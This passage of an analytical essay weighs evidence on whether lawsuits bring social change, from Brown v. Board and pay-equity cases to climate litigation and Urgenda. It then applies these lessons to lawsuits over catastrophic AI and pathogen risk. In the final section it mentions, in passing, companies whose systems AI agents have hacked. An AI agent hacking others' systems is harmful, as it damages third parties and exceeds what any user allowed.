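Rosenberg thought American courts faced three constraints. Judges can act only on claims that fit recognised rights, they seldom defy the rest of government for long, and they have no money or police of their own. He expected a ruling to produce major social change only if it had ample precedent, substantial support in Congress and the executive, and either some public support or little opposition. Even then, the people carrying it out needed a practical reason to comply, such as a grant they might lose.

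His best-known test was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. He tracked the share of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states who went to school with any white children.

| School year | Share in school with white children |
|---|---|
| 1954–55 | 0.001% |
| 1960–61 | 0.16% |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% |
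| 1970–71 | 85.9% |

A second *Brown* ruling, in 1955, set no deadline for desegregation and left the details to local federal judges. In *Tilting at Windmills*, Rosenberg (2006) calls the attempt to settle such deep conflicts through litigation a "hopeless quest". Desegregation increased only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Frankenberg, Siegel-Hawley and colleagues explain in *Southern Schools* that the Act forbade discrimination in any school district that took federal money and let the Justice Department sue. A year later Congress greatly increased federal spending on schools, so districts that discriminated had more money to lose.

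The table is strong evidence that the ruling did little by itself for a decade, but it does not prove that the ruling was unnecessary. In the border states, where officials resisted less, about half of Black children were in school with white children by 1960. The largest jump in the South also came after two more rulings, in 1968 and 1969, in which the Supreme Court told school boards to stop delaying. By then federal officials were prepared to enforce them.

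It is harder to say whether *Brown* helped bring about the Civil Rights Act. An essay from the Wilson Center describes a plausible chain of events in which the ruling raised hopes, the South's refusal to obey it angered Black students, and their sit-ins led to the mass protests that moved Congress to act. The essay's author began to doubt this chain after looking further into the history. If the ruling had drawn the country's attention to civil rights, one would expect a sustained rise in press coverage of the issue, but Rosenberg had found none.

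The legal historian Michael Klarman argued that *Brown* worked by a different route. On his account, the ruling enraged white Southern voters, who elected hard-line segregationists, whose police then attacked peaceful marchers in front of television cameras. The ruling would then have worked largely by provoking its opponents, which no lawyer could sensibly have planned. The dispute may never be settled, because nobody can test what would have happened without *Brown*.

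Some of the gains did not last. The share of Black students in majority-white Southern schools, a stricter measure than Rosenberg's, rose from zero to 43.5 per cent in 1988, according to PBS's *The return of school segregation in eight charts*. By 2011 it had fallen to about 23 per cent. Demographic change was part of the cause, but later court rulings also made it easier for school districts to get released from their integration orders.

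### Lawsuits that help even when they lose

Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) examines litigation over pay equity, starting with the people who sued. Pay equity is the idea that employers should pay as much for jobs done mostly by women as for jobs of comparable value done mostly by men. McCann studied more than a dozen disputes and interviewed over 140 union and feminist activists.

One example is Washington State, where a public employees' union sued the state, won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985. The state still settled, for raises worth more than $100 million. The lawsuit had brought publicity and given the union something to bargain with. McCann found that legal claims also changed how workers saw their pay. Many had taken low wages for granted until somebody described them as discrimination, and naming the grievance made it easier to organise around.

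His interviews show how a lawsuit can help a movement, but not how often it does. He chose workplaces where a campaign had already started, and activists may overrate a tactic they spent years on. He also didn't compare these workplaces with similar ones where nobody sued.

McCann's later book with George Lovell, *Union by Law*, is about Filipino American workers, and Dissent's *Litigation for the People* describes how anti-discrimination law became an organising tool for them. In a bitter example of a useful defeat, cannery workers in Alaska lost a discrimination case at the Supreme Court in 1989. Congress reversed much of the ruling in 1991, but company lobbyists had secured a clause that excluded the cannery workers' own case.

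McCann and Rosenberg disagree less than their books suggest. In *Law, Litigation, and the Politics of Social Movements*, McCann accepts that courts alone can rarely force broad change quickly. He objects that Rosenberg measures whether people obeyed the judges, when the plaintiffs may have wanted publicity, recruits or a better bargaining position. The criticism is fair, but it makes litigation hard to fault, since advocates can nearly always name some benefit of a case they lost.

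### Combining lawsuits with organising and legislation

Scott Cummings, a law professor at UCLA, studies campaigns in which a lawsuit is one tool among several. *Blue and Green* (2018), his book on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, follows one from start to finish:

1. In 2001 environmental groups and local residents sued over a new shipping terminal. They got a court to halt construction and won a settlement worth about $50 million.
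2. Environmentalists then joined forces with the Teamsters union, which wanted to organise the drivers of the ports' old diesel trucks. Most drivers were poorly paid independent contractors.
3. The coalition lobbied the city. In 2008 Los Angeles began banning old trucks from its port and told haulage companies to take on their drivers as employees.
4. The trucking industry sued, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit struck out the employment rule because federal law overrode it.

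The air became much cleaner, but the drivers remained contractors, and many now had to pay for expensive new trucks. The first lawsuit gave the campaign leverage that the groups could not have got by lobbying alone, and the industry's lawsuit took away half of what they won with it. Cummings documents each of these steps in detail, but one campaign cannot show how often the combination works. The port campaign also had a city government willing to legislate and a union with money, which few groups can count on.

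### The record of climate cases

Climate litigation offers a much larger sample and a closer comparison, because it also concerns a danger that lies partly in the future. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026), the annual count by the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, records 249 new cases in 2025 and a total of more than 3,600 in 62 countries since 1986. Success depends heavily on what the plaintiffs ask for.

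| Kind of case | Number | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| All cases against governments that reached a country's top court since 2015 | 215 | More than half helped climate action |
| Those challenging a government's whole climate policy | 49 | 18 helped, 31 did not |
| Claims for damages from companies over global warming | At least 43 filed | No damages |
| Demands that a company change its whole business | At least 25 filed | No order to change |
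| Complaints about false or misleading climate claims | At least 226 filed | Claimants won over 65% of those decided |

The closest to an exception was a 2021 Dutch court order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, which an appeal court overturned in 2024. Suing a company over false statements has worked much better than asking a judge to change how the company does business.

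These rates are a poor guide to what a new plaintiff should expect, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and appeal, and the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each outcome helped. A favourable judgment may also change nothing outside the court.

### What the Dutch government did after *Urgenda*

The most famous climate victory is *Urgenda v. the Netherlands*. A Dutch foundation, Urgenda, and nearly 900 citizens sued the state in 2013. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Existing policies would have cut them by about 17 per cent at most. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, which left the government a year to comply.

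The government closed one coal power station early and capped how much electricity the others could generate. Emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level, though a mild winter and the pandemic helped. They rose again in 2021. In June 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, the government lifted the cap on coal. About ten years after the first *Urgenda* ruling, the Hague district court that issued it found that Dutch climate policy still violated the rights of people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire. The government is appealing that decision.

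The case produced real measures, though some proved temporary. Setzer and Higham cite substantial evidence that rulings in the Netherlands, France, Germany and Ireland changed national policy, but describe more mixed results elsewhere. In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to set emissions targets for 2031 to 2049, and the legislature missed the deadline. A lawyer for the young plaintiffs still thinks the ruling strengthened the country's separate 2035 target. In New York, a judge ordered a state agency to issue overdue climate regulations. The agency appealed, and the governor began lobbying to weaken the underlying law.

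### What investors think a lawsuit costs

Lawsuits might also change companies by frightening their shareholders. Economists test this by comparing a share's return around the day of a filing or ruling with the return they would have expected:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1. If the market rises by 1 per cent and the share by 0.4 per cent, the abnormal return is −0.6 per cent.

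Misato Sato and colleagues, including Setzer and Higham, applied this method in 2024 to 108 climate lawsuits against 98 companies listed in the United States and Europe. A filing or an unfavourable decision lowered a company's value by 0.41 per cent on average. For the largest fossil fuel producers, the fall was 0.57 per cent after a filing and 1.5 per cent after an unfavourable decision. For an oil company worth $200 billion, those two falls would be about $1.1 billion and $3 billion.

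These are large sums for a charity to take off a company's value by filing a complaint. But share prices can move this much on an ordinary day, so the effect shows up only across many cases. The study measures what investors expected and does not show that any company emitted less. A company may treat a 0.5 per cent fall as a cost of doing business, and a company that is not publicly traded would have no share price to watch.

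### Three ways a lawsuit can backfire

**Litigation can set a bad precedent.** Baltimore sued oil companies in 2018 over the costs of climate change, and other Maryland governments followed. The state's Supreme Court has since held that federal law pre-empts such claims, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit*. That ruling also binds Maryland's lower state courts in future cases.

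A larger loss is possible in Boulder's similar suit against oil companies. Colorado's top court let it go ahead in 2025, and the companies took it to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard argument on 5 October 2026. Kusnetz (2026) wrote in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims survive. Thakore and Kim (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* that the Trump administration urged the justices to end the case. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the argument left the result open. LASST feared that the COVID-19 suits could do the same kind of damage on a smaller scale.

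**Court-centred advocacy can provoke political retaliation.** On 30 April 2025 the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from suing oil companies. Neither state had filed yet, and Hawaii did so the next day. Judge Helen Gillmor, who had dismissed the collider case in 2008, threw out the suit against Hawaii in April 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) explains that the federal government lacked standing, under the same rule that keeps private citizens who fear a catastrophe out of court. To find an injury, the judge would have had to predict what Hawaii would claim, whether it would win, how the companies would react, and whether their reaction would harm the United States, which she called "no more than conjecture", quoting the Supreme Court's ruling on chokeholds.

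The suit against Michigan failed for similar reasons, but in May 2026 the department sued Minnesota, which already had a case under way. Legislators may succeed where the department has not. Republicans in the U.S. Senate introduced a bill in April 2026 that would end climate suits against companies, and ministers in New Zealand have announced a law to protect companies there. The German state of Bavaria proposed similar protection after a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE, even though the farmer lost.

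Scholars use "backlash" to mean a reaction that leaves a movement worse off than if it had never sued. Rosenberg thought same-sex marriage was an example. After the top court in Massachusetts allowed it in 2003, thirteen states banned it in their constitutions within about a year. Cummings and the law professor Douglas NeJaime replied that opponents in California had been organising bans before any court victory there, and that the movement's lawyers had first built partnership rights through the legislature. In 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, and most officials complied quickly. Opposition that follows a lawsuit might therefore have arisen without it, and a setback may be temporary.

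**Court-centred advocacy can use up money and time.** Rosenberg compared litigation to "flypaper" because it attracts reformers and then holds them. The *Juliana* plaintiffs spent ten years in court without reaching a trial. Defending a lawsuit can also drain a movement. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded a pipeline company $667 million against Greenpeace over protests at Standing Rock, which a judge later cut roughly in half. Setzer and Higham regard the case as a suit meant to silence critics, and say it is still diverting Greenpeace's resources from its campaigns. The case arose from protests, not from a lawsuit by Greenpeace, but charities that sue rich companies run a similar risk, as OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics showed.

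### How much of this applies to AI and pathogens?

Rulings in the AI cases look easier to enforce than *Brown*. The political scientist Matthew Hall, using a method much like Rosenberg's, found that the Supreme Court has a good deal of power when judges can carry out a ruling themselves. Ending segregation required thousands of school boards to act, whereas the November suit names five companies, and a judge could fine any that disobeyed. Dangerous pathogen research is more scattered, but much of it depends on federal grants. The threat of losing federal money is what got Southern schools to desegregate, though it would not work on private laboratories that take none.

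Other lessons apply poorly to catastrophic risk. The workers McCann studied had wages at stake and could strike, vote and recruit their colleagues. People who might die in a future catastrophe don't know who they are, so LASST has to rely on the support of groups with present complaints, such as artists, parents and companies whose systems AI agents have hacked. These allies may reasonably settle for protections that don't reduce the risk of extinction.

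Time is the greatest difference. Sixteen years passed between *Brown* and widespread integration, and *Urgenda* took six years from filing to final judgment. If the November plaintiffs are right about how soon the danger will arrive, only the early effects of a lawsuit will come in time, such as documents from discovery, nervous investors or a defendant who changes course before the judge rules. Unlike a union that loses a pay case and can try again in ten years, a movement against an irreversible catastrophe may not get another chance, so the useful defeats McCann describes offer it less comfort. But delay is worth more to it than it was to the civil rights movement, provided that somebody uses the time to make the technology safer.

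People who know this history draw different conclusions from it. Someone persuaded by Rosenberg would spend the money on legislation, and some of the effective altruists in Bliss's study started with a similar view. Cummings's work suggests asking who will be ready to lobby the day after the ruling. People also disagree about how much to ask a court for. The climate record favours narrow claims about false statements or specific broken rules, which is a point for LASST's hacking suit over the request to freeze the whole industry. Supporters of the broader suit can answer that *Urgenda* also asked for something no court had ordered, and that plaintiffs in other countries copied it after it won.
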